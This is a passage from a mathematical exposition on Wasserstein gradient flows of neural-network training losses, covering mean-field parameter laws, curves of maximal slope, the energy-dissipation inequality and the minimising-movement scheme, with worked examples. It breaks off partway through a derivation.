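# Gradient flows of training losses over probability measures: curves of maximal slope and convergence to minimisers

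## How a training loss becomes a function of a probability measure

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Training means choosing the parameters to make the training loss small, where the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a short step in the direction in parameter space in which the loss falls fastest. As the steps shrink, the sequence of parameters approaches a continuous curve, called the gradient flow of the loss.

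A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight chord between two of its points, so every point with zero gradient is a minimum. A neural network's loss has points where the gradient is zero but the loss is still high, and nothing in general prevents gradient descent from ending at one. Large networks nevertheless often train to a loss close to the smallest possible. One attempt to explain this assumes a very wide network, with so many neurons that only their distribution over parameter space matters. Gradient descent then becomes a steepest-descent curve in a space of probability measures, which can be studied with tools from optimal transport, the theory of moving mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

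When training is described as a curve of probability measures, a theorem can establish that the curve exists, that it converges over time, or that its limit has the smallest possible loss. Each of these needs its own proof. Even for neurons with only two parameters, the curve can exist and converge to a limit that does not minimise the loss.

Four groups published this description in April and May 2018. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) shows that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples, follows a deterministic partial differential equation when the steps are small and there are far more neurons than parameters per neuron. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proves the same kind of law of large numbers without assuming bounded gradients. It also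 reports that networks trained on handwritten digits had nearly identical histograms of output weights at 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) treats the neurons as interacting particles and calculates how far a finite network fluctuates around the limit. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) mainly studies where the limiting flow ends up for a general convex loss.

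### From a list of neurons to a parameter law

A two-layer network with N neurons computes

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ σ(aᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N.

Here x is the input and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the rectified linear unit σ(s) = max(s, 0). Neuron i has an output weight wᵢ and inner parameters θᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ). We write u = (w, θ) for all the parameters of one neuron and Φ(u) for the function of x it contributes. Then Φ(w, θ) = w φ(θ), where φ(θ) is the function x ↦ σ(a·x + b), and the network is the average f = (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(uᵢ). Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) point out in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that a multi-head attention layer, a building block of transformers, is also an average of this form, with attention heads in place of neurons.

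The loss is a function R of the network's output function f. The standard choice is the squared loss, where R(f) is half the average of (f(x) − y)² over the data and y is the desired output for x. This R is convex in f, so all the non-convexity of training comes from how f depends on the parameters.

Renumbering the neurons does not change f, so f depends only on how the neurons lie in parameter space. To record this, put a mass 1/N at each uᵢ. The result is a probability measure, μ_N = (1/N) Σᵢ δ(uᵢ), where δ(u) stands for a unit mass at the single point u, and the average over neurons is the integral of Φ against μ_N. But the integral makes sense for other probability measures too, including those with a smooth density. For any probability measure μ on parameter space (subject to a moment condition, explained below), set

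F(μ) = R(∫Φ dμ).

The measure μ is the *parameter law* of the network, and F is the *loss functional*. A finite network with N neurons corresponds to a parameter law made of N atoms of mass 1/N. Mei and colleagues find that, for the squared loss and under mild assumptions, the best such network has a loss within order 1/N of that of the best parameter law, so allowing all parameter laws changes the minimum loss little when N is large. General parameter laws also make symmetry easier to use, because if rotations leave the data distribution unchanged, they can leave μ unchanged too. This is impossible for a finite set of points away from the origin.

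The output weight w may be negative, so the network could be described by a signed measure on the θ-space alone. Chizat and Bach instead make w another coordinate of the particle, which keeps the measure a probability measure and lets weight and position evolve in the same way. Because Φ is linear in w, the output function depends only on the average of w at each θ. Many different parameter laws therefore give the same function, and a minimiser of F is typically far from unique. *The Continuous Formulation of Shallow Neural Networks as Wasserstein-Type Gradient Flows*, by Fernández-Real and Figalli, uses this dependence on the average to build an alternative formulation.

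What does the passage to measures buy? Take two parameter laws μ and ν and mix them, keeping a fraction 1 − a of the first and a fraction a of the second. The output function of the mixture is the same mixture of the two output functions, because the integral is linear in the measure. Since R is convex,

F((1 − a)μ + aν) ≤ (1 − a)F(μ) + aF(ν).

So F is convex under mixing of measures, for any nonlinearity σ, even though the original problem is badly non-convex in the list of parameters.

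Mei and colleagues explain why gradient descent need not find a global minimum even though F is convex along straight lines between measures. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously through parameter space, so a neuron cannot vanish at one point and reappear at another. As long as the neurons occupy two separate regions, the share of mass in each region stays fixed. Moving along a straight line between two measures mixes them, which removes mass in some places and creates it in others. Training cannot follow these lines, so a geometry suited to training has to measure change by how far mass travels.

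### Distance as the cost of moving mass

If a parameter u has law μ and T maps parameter space to itself, the *push-forward* T♯μ is the law of T(u). For a finite network, this means that each atom moves from uᵢ to T(uᵢ) and keeps its mass.

Maps are not quite enough to compare two arbitrary laws, since a single atom may have to split in order to match two. Optimal transport therefore works with *couplings*. A coupling π of μ and ν is a probability measure on pairs (u, v) whose first entry has law μ and whose second has law ν; it specifies how much mass goes from each u to each v. The *Wasserstein distance* is the root of the least mean squared displacement,

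W2(μ, ν)² = minimum over couplings π of ∫ |u − v|² dπ(u, v).

We consider only laws μ with *finite second moment*, meaning ∫|u|² dμ(u) < ∞, because W2 is finite between any two such laws and is a distance on the set of them.

A calculation on the line shows how it works. Let μ have mass ½ at 0 and ½ at 2, and let ν have mass ½ at 1 and ½ at 5. If an amount p of the mass at 0 goes to 1, the remaining ½ − p goes to 5, and then ½ − p must go from 2 to 1 and p from 2 to 5. The cost is

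p·1 + (½ − p)·25 + (½ − p)·1 + p·9 = 13 − 16p.

The minimum is at p = ½, where no paths cross, and the cost is 5. So W2(μ, ν) = √5, about 2.24.

The optimal coupling also gives a path from μ to ν along which each bit of mass moves in a straight line at constant speed. This path is a *geodesic*, a shortest path for W2. In the example, the measure halfway along it has two atoms, at ½ and 3½. The mixing path meets the geodesic only at the endpoints, and its halfway measure has four atoms, each of mass ¼, at 0, 1, 2 and 5.

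Mixing can move a measure a large W2 distance relative to the amount of mass transferred. Start with a unit mass at u and transfer a small fraction ε of it to a distant point v. The mean squared displacement is ε|u − v|², so the W2 distance is √ε |u − v|, and √ε is far larger than ε when ε is small. If the transfer lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε, the decrease per unit of W2 distance shrinks to zero with ε. Steepest descent with respect to W2 therefore does not take such a step, even if moving mass to v would greatly lower the loss.

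### The first variation and the speed of a neuron

The derivative of F with respect to the measure is a function on parameter space. The *first variation* F′(μ), in the definition that Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, gives, satisfies

F((1 − ε)μ + εν) = F(μ) + ε ∫ F′(μ) d(ν − μ) + o(ε)

for every competing law ν, where o(ε) stands for an error much smaller than ε. Adding a constant to F′(μ) changes nothing here, because ν − μ has total mass zero. For F(μ) = R(∫Φ dμ) the natural choice is

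F′(μ)(u) = ⟨R′(∫Φ dμ), Φ(u)⟩,

with R′ the gradient of R and the brackets an inner product between functions of the input. For the squared loss this is the data average of (f(x) − y) times the output of a neuron at u. In words, F′(μ)(u) measures how strongly a neuron with parameters u correlates with the network's current error. Where it is negative, a little extra mass would reduce the loss.

Now return to N neurons and differentiate the loss with respect to the parameters of one of them. The chain rule gives (1/N)∇F′(μ_N)(uᵢ). The factor 1/N appears because each neuron supplies only that share of the output, and left alone it would make every neuron in a wide network almost motionless. Chizat and Bach multiply the gradient by N, which amounts to giving each particle the mass 1/N, and the equation of motion becomes

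duᵢ/dt = −∇F′(μ_N)(uᵢ).

The right-hand side now depends on N only through μ_N. Neurons move by a finite amount in a finite time, however many there are. The discrete-time version in Sirignano and Spiliopoulos has the same effect, because each training step shifts a neuron by an amount of order 1/N and N steps make up one unit of time t.

This *mean-field* scaling depends on the 1/N in front of the sum. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) show that a wide network enters the "lazy" regime if the prefactor is larger, such as 1/√N, and the outputs of the initial neurons average to zero. In this regime, the parameters barely move and the network behaves like its linear approximation around their initial values.

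### The continuity equation

The law μ_N moves because its atoms move, and the motion can be written without mentioning atoms. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derive the equation by following averages. Pick any smooth function χ on parameter space that vanishes outside a bounded region, and differentiate its average over the neurons:

d/dt (1/N) Σᵢ χ(uᵢ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇χ(uᵢ)·duᵢ/dt = −∫ ∇χ·∇F′(μ_N) dμ_N.

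Both ends of this line make sense for an arbitrary parameter law. A family of laws μₜ that satisfies the corresponding identity for every such χ solves the *continuity equation*

∂ₜμₜ + div(vₜ μₜ) = 0, with velocity vₜ = −∇F′(μₜ).

The equation expresses conservation of mass, meaning that the mass in a region changes only by what flows across its boundary. With this velocity, it is the *Wasserstein gradient flow* of F. Its solution is a push-forward of the initial law, μₜ = (Tₜ)♯μ₀, where Tₜ sends each starting point to its position at training time t. The neurons interact because each one's velocity depends on μₜ and hence on all the others.

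The gradient flow of a network with N neurons, viewed as a measure made of moving atoms, solves the equation exactly. Chizat and Bach prove, under regularity and growth conditions on Φ and R, that if the initial atoms converge in W2 to a law μ₀ as N grows, then these finite flows converge to the Wasserstein gradient flow starting from μ₀.

Along the flow the loss falls at the rate

dF(μₜ)/dt = −∫ |∇F′(μₜ)|² dμₜ.

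F stops decreasing only when μ is a *critical point*, meaning that ∇F′(μ) is zero wherever μ has mass. Being a minimiser is a much stronger property, because it also constrains F′(μ) where there are no neurons. For convex R, Chizat and Bach show that μ is a minimiser exactly when F′(μ) is nonnegative on the whole parameter space and zero wherever μ has mass. For a network without a penalty on its weights, F′(μ)(w, θ) is proportional to w, which can take either sign, so F′(μ) can be nonnegative everywhere only if it is zero everywhere.

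### The product example

The smallest case in which all this can be computed by hand has neurons with two real parameters, w and θ, and no input at all. Each neuron outputs the product wθ, the network outputs the average, and the target is 1. With m = ∫wθ dμ,

F(μ) = ½(m − 1)².

(Up to the factor ½, this is the one-dimensional case of the linear network that Peyré uses as a toy model of training, with input 1 and target 1.) The first variation is F′(μ)(w, θ) = (m − 1)wθ, and the equations of motion are

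dw/dt = (1 − m)θ, dθ/dt = (1 − m)w.

The point masses at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have m = 1, since the two minus signs cancel, so both have zero loss. Any mixture of them also has m = 1, so the loss stays at zero along the mixing path, as convexity under mixing requires.

The result is different when one point mass is moved to the other by transport. The geodesic between them is a single point mass travelling along the segment that joins them. After a fraction r of the way, it is at (1 − 2r, 1 − 2r), where m = (1 − 2r)² and the loss is 8r²(1 − r)². The loss rises from zero to ½ at the midpoint (0, 0), then falls back to zero.

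A functional is *displacement convex* if it is convex along every W2 geodesic, meaning that its value at fraction r of the way along is at most (1 − r) times its value at the start plus r times its value at the end. Here that bound is zero at every r, but F equals ½ at the midpoint, so F is not displacement convex even though it is convex under mixing. With the squared loss, F is an interaction energy built from a kernel that couples pairs of neurons. Peyré (2025) notes in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that positive definiteness of such a kernel gives convexity under mixing but does not guarantee displacement convexity.

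If the training loss were displacement convex, every critical point would be a global minimiser. At a critical μ, the loss has zero initial rate of change along any geodesic that leaves μ, and a convex function whose initial slope is zero never falls below its starting value. Convexity under mixing does not support this argument because the flow does not move along mixtures, so a theory of convergence must rely on something else.

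The flow can get stuck at a measure that is not a minimiser, such as the point mass at (0, 0). There m = 0 and the loss is ½, while the minimum is 0. The first variation is −wθ, whose gradient vanishes at the origin, so the point mass is critical and the flow started there never moves. But F′(μ) equals −1 at (1, 1), so shifting a small fraction ε of the mass to that point would lower the loss to ½(1 − ε)², a decrease of about ε. The shift covers a W2 distance of √(2ε), so the decrease per unit of distance is about √(ε/2). This tends to zero as ε → 0, which is why steepest descent does not make the shift.

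The flow can also reach this point from elsewhere. If all the mass starts at (a, −a) for some a > 0, then m = −a² and the equations of motion reduce to da/dt = −(1 + a²)a, so a shrinks to zero at least exponentially fast. The flow exists for all time and converges to a parameter law with loss ½. An initial law with a single atom is very special, but Fernández-Real and Figalli observe that the flow never increases the number of atoms, so starting from a few atoms does not generally lead to a global minimiser. Global convergence theorems, such as Chizat and Bach's, therefore require the initial law to be spread widely enough over parameter space.

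## What a curve of maximal slope is

The continuity equation describes training through the velocity −∇F′(μₜ) of each neuron. The space of probability measures has distances between laws but no vectors from one law to another, and so no velocities of its own. One can still define steepest descent there using only distances and values of the loss. *Gradient Flows in Metric Spaces and in the Space of Probability Measures* (Ambrosio, Gigli and Savaré, 2005) built a general theory on this idea, after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto had recognised certain diffusion equations as steepest descent in W2. The definition works for any distance, so it applies to shallow networks with W2 and to deep networks, which need a different distance.

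### Steepest descent as an energy balance

Take a smooth function f of finitely many variables and a smooth curve x(t). Expanding a square and using the chain rule gives

½|x′ + ∇f(x)|² = ½|x′|² + ½|∇f(x)|² + d/dt f(x(t)).

The left side is never negative, so f can never fall faster than the rate ½|x′|² + ½|∇f(x)|². (This is Young's inequality, ab ≤ ½a² + ½b², applied to vectors.) The left side is zero exactly when x′ = −∇f(x). The single scalar condition

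d/dt f(x(t)) ≤ −½|x′|² − ½|∇f(x)|²

is therefore equivalent to the whole vector equation of gradient flow.

A curve can fail the condition by heading in the wrong direction or by moving at the wrong speed. If it follows −∇f at twice the proper speed, f falls at the rate 2|∇f|², but the condition requires 2½|∇f|². At half speed, f falls at ½|∇f|², but the condition requires ⅝|∇f|². Taking lengths on both sides of the flow equation and requiring only |x′| = |∇f(x)| would not be enough because, as Ambrosio and colleagues point out, this loses information. A curve running around a level set of f at that speed would satisfy this equation without ever lowering f.

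### Speed and slope without vectors

Both lengths in the condition have counterparts in a space X that has only a distance d. The speed of a curve is its *metric derivative*,

|x′|(t) = lim d(x(t + h), x(t)) / |h| as h → 0.

This limit need not exist for every curve, so the theory uses *absolutely continuous* curves, for which d(x(t₁), x(t₂)) is at most the integral of some fixed integrable function k from t₁ to t₂. Ambrosio and colleagues prove that such a curve has a metric derivative at almost every time, and that |x′| is the smallest k that satisfies this bound.

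Mixing two measures need not give an absolutely continuous curve. Suppose a fraction a of the mass sits at 1 and the rest at 0, and a grows from 0 to 1. Raising a by h covers a W2 distance of √h, so the difference quotient is 1/√h, which tends to infinity as h → 0. The path is also infinitely long, because the lengths of n equal steps add up to √n, which grows without bound as n increases.

The root-mean-square speed of the neurons under a velocity field v is ‖v‖_μ, the square root of ∫|v|² dμ. Ambrosio and colleagues show that, under a mild continuity condition on the curve, a curve of laws μₜ is absolutely continuous in W2 if and only if it solves the continuity equation for some velocity field vₜ whose size ‖vₜ‖ is integrable in time. The metric derivative |μ′| is at most ‖vₜ‖ for every such field, with equality for exactly one. The other fields include motion that doesn't change the law.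 For example, if a uniform law on a circle rotates about its centre, every point moves but the law stays the same, so |μ′| = 0. The field that attains equality is always a limit of gradients of smooth functions.

For the length of the gradient, the metric counterpart is the *metric slope*,

|∂f|(x) = lim sup of max(f(x) − f(y), 0) / d(x, y) as y → x.

For a smooth function on Euclidean space, the slope equals |∇f(x)|. The slope counts only decreases, so at 0 the function |x| has slope 0 and the function −|x| has slope 1. The slope is zero at every local minimum, but it can also be zero elsewhere. At the point mass at (0, 0) in the product example, moving a small distance h lowers the loss by at most order h², so the slope is zero although the loss is ½.

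One more notion links slope and speed. A function g on X is an *upper gradient* of f if, along every absolutely continuous curve,

|f(x(t₂)) − f(x(t₁))| ≤ ∫ g(x(t)) |x′|(t) dt, integrated from t₁ to t₂.

So g bounds how much f can change per unit of length travelled. The metric slope is not always an upper gradient. For example, the function equal to 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0 has slope zero everywhere but still jumps. Ambrosio and colleagues call the integral bound a strong upper gradient property, and prove that in general the slope satisfies only a weaker version, which bounds the derivative of f along the curve at almost every time. Some convexity of f is enough to give the strong version, but Santambrogio (2016), in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*, stresses that a sufficiently smooth functional can have it without convexity. This matters for training losses, which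 are usually not displacement convex.

### The energy-dissipation inequality

A *curve of maximal slope* for f is an absolutely continuous curve along which f never increases and, at almost every time,

d/dt f(x(t)) ≤ −½|x′|²(t) − ½|∂f|²(x(t)).

Integrating from t₁ to t₂ gives the *energy-dissipation inequality*,

f(x(t₂)) + ½∫|x′|² dt + ½∫|∂f|²(x) dt ≤ f(x(t₁)).

If the slope is an upper gradient, then f falls by at most ∫|∂f| |x′| dt, and Young's inequality bounds this by the same two integrals. The earlier inequality is therefore an equality, called the *energy-dissipation identity*. Equality must also hold in Young's inequality, so the speed equals the slope and −df/dt = |x′|² = |∂f|² at almost every time.

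Without the upper gradient property, the two integrals can add up to less than the decrease in the function. Let f(x) = −x for x < 1 and f(x) = −x − 1 for x ≥ 1. The curve x(t) = t has speed 1, and the slope of f along it is 1. From t = 0 to t = 2, f falls by 3 but the integrals add up to 2. The remaining decrease of 1 comes from the jump at x = 1.

Definitions in the literature differ slightly on these points. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, compare several and find that the choice makes no difference for their loss, which is locally Lipschitz and has a suitable upper gradient. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) extends the definition to an energy that changes with time, and treats the inequality and the identity as separate notions.

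The identity also limits how far the parameter law can move during training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared distance between x(t₁) and x(t₂) is at most (t₂ − t₁)∫|x′|² dt, and the integral equals the fall in f. If the loss is nonnegative and starts at F(μ₀), the parameter law therefore moves a distance of at most √(T·F(μ₀)) in training time T. Peyré notes that the bound is larger by a factor of √2 if only the inequality holds. Both bounds grow with T, so neither rules out the parameters drifting to infinity as T → ∞.

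### A stronger definition, and what it costs

Uniqueness calls for a different inequality. Suppose that f on Euclidean space is *λ-convex*, meaning that f(x) − ½λ|x|² is convex. A negative λ is allowed, and then f may be non-convex to a limited degree. Along the gradient flow, for any fixed point y,

d/dt ½|x(t) − y|² = ∇f(x(t))·(y − x(t)) ≤ f(y) − f(x(t)) − ½λ|x(t) − y|².

The two ends of this line contain only distances and values of f. In a metric space the *evolution variational inequality* requires, for every y,

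½ d/dt d(x(t), y)² + ½λ d(x(t), y)² ≤ f(y) − f(x(t)).

Now take two curves x(t) and y(t) that both satisfy it, and apply each one's inequality with the other curve's current position as the comparison point. When the two are added, the values of f cancel, and what remains gives

d(x(t), y(t)) ≤ e^(−λt) d(x(0), y(0)).

Two curves with the same starting point must coincide, whatever the sign of λ.

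Every curve that satisfies the evolution variational inequality also satisfies the energy-dissipation identity, a result that Santambrogio credits to Savaré. The converse is false. One counterexample is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on the plane, with distance measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. The slope of f is 1 everywhere. Any curve with x₁′ = −1 and |x₂′| ≤ 1 has speed 1, and f falls along it at the rate 1 = ½ + ½, so the identity holds. Infinitely many curves of maximal slope start at each point, because moving in x₂ at a rate of at most 1 does not change the speed, and none of them satisfies the evolution variational inequality. Ambrosio and colleagues had listed uniqueness for convex functionals as an open problem even in Banach spaces. The plane with this distance is a Banach space and f is linear, so the example shows that uniqueness can fail.

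Existence is easier to prove under the weaker definition. Santambrogio describes how a limit of small minimising steps yields a curve satisfying the energy-dissipation inequality under mild assumptions on compactness and semicontinuity. The evolution variational inequality is much more demanding, because if a curve satisfying it starts from every point, then f must be λ-convex along geodesics. *Lecture Notes on Gradient Flows and Optimal Transport* (2010) assumes this convexity and derives most of its theory without compactness arguments. For W2, Ambrosio and colleagues prove that if a lower semicontinuous functional is λ-convex along geodesics, at most one Wasserstein gradient flow starts from each law, and the evolution variational inequality characterises it. So a training loss that is not displacement convex may still have a unique flow if it is λ-convex along geodesics for some negative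 λ.

### The slope of a smooth training loss

For F(μ) = R(∫Φ dμ) the metric slope has an explicit formula:

|∂F|(μ) = ‖∇F′(μ)‖_μ, the root of ∫|∇F′(μ)|² dμ.

Suppose for simplicity that Φ has bounded second derivatives and that R is smooth. Let ν be a law close to μ, and let π be an optimal coupling of the two. The change in the network's output is ∫(Φ(v) − Φ(u)) dπ(u, v). Expanding Φ around u to first order leaves an error of order W2(μ, ν)², since W2² is exactly the mean of |v − u|². Applying R then gives

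F(ν) − F(μ) = ∫ ∇F′(μ)(u)·(v − u) dπ(u, v) + o(W2(μ, ν)).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the integral is at least −‖∇F′(μ)‖_μ W2(μ, ν). Moving from μ to a nearby law ν therefore decreases F by at most ‖∇F′(μ)‖_μ per unit of W2 distance, up to an error that vanishes as ν → μ.

Moving every neuron from u to u − h∇F′(μ)(u), for a small h > 0, gives laws that achieve this bound in the limit. The move covers a distance of at most h‖∇F′(μ)‖_μ, and the loss falls by h‖∇F′(μ)‖²_μ up to an error of smaller order than h. The fall in loss divided by the distance is therefore at least ‖∇F′(μ)‖_μ in the limit, which proves the formula. The move is a step of ordinary gradient descent, with each neuron moving down its own gradient.

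The first step covers every nearby law, including those obtained by splitting an atom into many pieces. Splitting neurons therefore decreases the loss no faster, to first order, than moving them whole.

### Why the two definitions give the same curves

Let μₜ be any absolutely continuous curve, and let vₜ be the velocity field without wasted motion, so that ‖vₜ‖ = |μ′|(t). Ambrosio and colleagues prove that, at almost every time, an optimal coupling of μₜ and μₜ₊ₕ displaces each u by hvₜ(u) to first order in h. Putting this into the expansion of F gives the chain rule

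dF(μₜ)/dt = ∫ ∇F′(μₜ)·vₜ dμₜ.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, |dF/dt| ≤ |∂F|(μₜ)|μ′|(t). Since F is locally Lipschitz in W2 under these smoothness assumptions, we can integrate this bound, so the metric slope is an upper gradient.

Suppose first that μₜ solves the Wasserstein gradient flow equation. Then the loss falls at the rate ‖∇F′(μₜ)‖², as we derived from the continuity equation. Half of this rate equals ½|∂F|²(μₜ) by the slope formula. The other half is at least ½|μ′|²(t), because the metric derivative never exceeds the norm of any velocity field that drives the curve. The energy-dissipation inequality follows.

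Conversely, let μₜ be a curve of maximal slope. With the chain rule and the slope formula, its defining inequality becomes

½∫ |vₜ + ∇F′(μₜ)|² dμₜ ≤ 0.

So vₜ = −∇F′(μₜ) wherever μₜ has mass, and the curve solves the Wasserstein gradient flow equation. The formula for vₜ again comes from the equality case of Young's inequality, with an integral over neurons in place of a sum over coordinates.

Ambrosio and colleagues prove the equivalence for a wider class of functionals, using a generalised gradient where F is not smooth. The argument is now standard in the theory of transformers. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, use it for the distribution of attention parameters during training. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) applies the equivalence to the movement of tokens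 through the network. For a flow given by an explicit push-forward, *Finite-dimensional reduction of a Wasserstein gradient flow and sharp decay rates* (2026) proves the slope formula, then the upper gradient property, and then the energy-dissipation identity.

### A finite network is already such a curve

The equivalence also holds for finitely many neurons. Let G(u₁, …, u_N) = F(μ_N) be the loss of a network with N neurons, and let τ be the time variable of its ordinary gradient flow. Setting t = τ/N is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by N, and with that scaling the law μ_N solves the Wasserstein gradient flow equation exactly. It is therefore a curve of maximal slope for F that starts from N atoms. Gradient descent follows this curve in the limit of small steps.

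The rescaling arises because the two spaces measure length differently. If each neuron moves a short way from uᵢ to vᵢ, the W2 distance is the square root of (1/N) Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|², which is 1/√N times the Euclidean distance between the two lists of parameters. Slopes are therefore √N times larger in W2. The squared slope |∂F|(μ_N)² is the average of |∇F′(μ_N)(uᵢ)|² over the neurons, which equals N|∇G|².

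### A flow that only translates

The whole definition can be checked by hand on a loss that depends only on a mean. Let each neuron have one real parameter u and output u itself, with target 1. With m = ∫u dμ,

F(μ) = ½(m − 1)².

The first variation is F′(μ)(u) = (m − 1)u, and its derivative m − 1 is the same at every u. All neurons therefore move with the common velocity 1 − m, and the law slides along the line without changing shape. The mean obeys dm/dt = 1 − m, so starting from m₀ it is

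mₜ = 1 − (1 − m₀)e^(−t).

Up to time t the law has moved by (1 − m₀)(1 − e^(−t)).

Here the speed and slope can be computed directly from their definitions. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the means of two laws differ by at most their W2 distance, with equality when one law is a translation of the other. The speed, or metric derivative, is therefore |1 − mₜ|. Since F depends only on the mean, translating the law lowers it fastest, and the slope is also |1 − mₜ|. The loss is ½(1 − m₀)²e^(−2t), and it falls at the rate (1 − mₜ)², with the speed and slope terms each contributing half.

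If the initial law has mass ½ at −1 and ½ at 1, then m₀ = 0 and the initial loss is ½. At time t = ln 2, about 0.69, the mean is ½ and the loss is ⅛, a fall of 0.375. The table compares the flow with two other curves that start from the same law and also bring the mean to ½ at that time. One translates the law at constant speed. The other moves only the right-hand atom, at the speed that keeps the mean, and so the loss, equal to the flow's at every moment.

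| Curve | Fall in loss | ½∫ speed² | ½∫ slope² | Sum of the integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Translation at constant speed | 0.375 | 0.1803 | 0.2022 | 0.3825 |
| Right-hand atom only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

Only the flow satisfies the balance. The constant-speed curve misses it by 0.0075, because the law moves too slowly at first and too fast later. Moving a single atom misses by far more, even though the loss at each time is the same as the flow's. This is because W2 is based on squared displacement, and one atom moving alone has to travel twice as far as each of two atoms moving together to raise the mean by the same amount.

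As t → ∞, the mean tends to 1 and the loss to zero. The two atoms end at 0 and 2. If all the mass had started at 0, with the same mean and initial loss, it would have ended at 1. Every law with mean 1 is a minimiser, and the flow converges to the one that is a translate of the initial law μ₀. This is the minimiser closest to μ₀, since any law with mean 1 lies at least |1 − m₀| away from μ₀ and the translate lies exactly that far.

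The mean varies linearly along W2 geodesics, so this F is displacement convex and the evolution variational inequality holds with λ = 0. The W2 distance between two flows therefore never increases. It decreases if their means differ, because both means tend to 1, but any difference in shape remains. The two initial laws just described have the same mean and are at W2 distance 1. The flow translates both by the same amount, so their distance remains 1 in the limit.

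## When the flow exists and is unique

A formula gives the whole flow when the law only translates, but for a general functional we have to prove that a curve satisfying the energy-dissipation inequality exists. Ennio De Giorgi, who had introduced curves of maximal slope with Marino and Tosques in 1980, proposed a construction that uses only distances and values of the functional. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto used it in 1998 for diffusion equations in W2, where it is usually called JKO, after their initials.

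### Building the curve from small minimisations

Fix a time step τ > 0 and a starting point x₀ in a metric space. Given x_k, choose x_{k+1} as a minimiser of

F(x) + d(x, x_k)²/(2τ).

The second term penalises long moves, more heavily when τ is small. This procedure is called the *minimising-movement scheme*. In Euclidean space the gradient of the sum vanishes at the minimiser, so (x_{k+1} − x_k)/τ = −∇F(x_{k+1}). This is the implicit Euler method, which evaluates the gradient at the end of the step, whereas gradient descent is the explicit method and evaluates it at the start. Santambrogio notes that the explicit method is easier to run, but only the implicit one guarantees that F never increases.

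Both methods are easy to compute for the loss F(μ) = ½(m − 1)², where m is the mean of μ. Translating μ changes its mean by a given amount over the shortest distance, so an implicit step divides the error 1 − m by 1 + τ, while an explicit step multiplies it by 1 − τ. Starting from an error of 1, with τ = 0.1, the error at time 1 is 0.386 for the implicit method and 0.349 for the explicit method, compared with e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 for the flow. With τ = 3, each implicit step divides the error by 4, but each explicit step doubles it and flips its sign.

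Each step needs a minimiser. To show that one exists, take a sequence of points whose penalised values approach the infimum. The coercivity hypothesis is that F is bounded below, or at least falls no faster than a multiple of the squared distance, and it keeps these points in a bounded region when τ is small. If the sublevel sets are also compact, meaning that sequences with bounded values and bounded distances have convergent subsequences, then some subsequence of these points converges. If F is *lower semicontinuous*, so that its value at a limit is never above the limit of its values, then the limit of that subsequence is a minimiser.

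A bounded sequence in W2 may have no convergent subsequence. For example, the laws with mass 1/n at distance √n from the origin and the rest at the origin all lie at W2 distance 1 from the point mass at the origin, and no subsequence converges in W2. They do converge to that point mass *narrowly*, which means that the averages of all bounded continuous functions converge. W2 balls are compact for narrow convergence, so many proofs use it in place of W2 convergence. But then F must be lower semicontinuous for narrow convergence too, and some training losses are not. In the product example, where a neuron (w, θ) outputs wθ and the target is 1, suppose mass 1/n is at (√n, √n) and the rest is at (0, 0). The mass at (√n, √n) contributes the network's entire output, which is 1 for every n, so the loss is zero. The narrow limit has all its mass at (0, 0), so its output is 0 and its loss is ½.

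The *Lecture Notes on Gradient Flows and Optimal Transport* describe a relaxed scheme that uses approximate minimisers. It needs no compactness, only a complete space and a lower semicontinuous functional with a quadratic lower bound. Without compactness, convergence requires some form of convexity.

*The steps cannot be too long.* Comparing x_{k+1} with the option of staying at x_k gives

F(x_{k+1}) + d(x_{k+1}, x_k)²/(2τ) ≤ F(x_k).

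Adding these up over all steps bounds the sum of the squared step lengths by 2τC, where C = F(x₀) − inf F. Let x^τ(t) be the piecewise constant curve that takes the values x_k at times kτ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its positions at times t₁ < t₂ are at most √(2C(t₂ − t₁ + τ)) apart. This bound is uniform in τ and uses only that F is bounded below.

*A subsequence converges.* The curves x^τ are equicontinuous up to an error of order √τ, and they remain in a compact sublevel set on each bounded time interval. By the Ascoli–Arzelà theorem, there is a sequence of step sizes τ → 0 along which the curves converge uniformly to a limit x(t). De Giorgi called such limits generalised minimising movements. Another sequence of step sizes might give a different limit, so this argument proves existence but not uniqueness.

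*The limit satisfies the energy-dissipation inequality.* The one-step estimate above is too weak for this, because it contains half the squared speed but no slope. De Giorgi recovered the missing half by varying the step size. For 0 < h ≤ τ let y_h minimise F(y) + d(y, x_k)²/(2h), and let E(h) be the minimum value. As h grows the penalty weakens, and E falls at the rate d(y_h, x_k)²/(2h²). Integrating from 0 to τ gives

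F(x_{k+1}) + d(x_{k+1}, x_k)²/(2τ) + ∫ d(y_h, x_k)²/(2h²) dh ≤ F(x_k).

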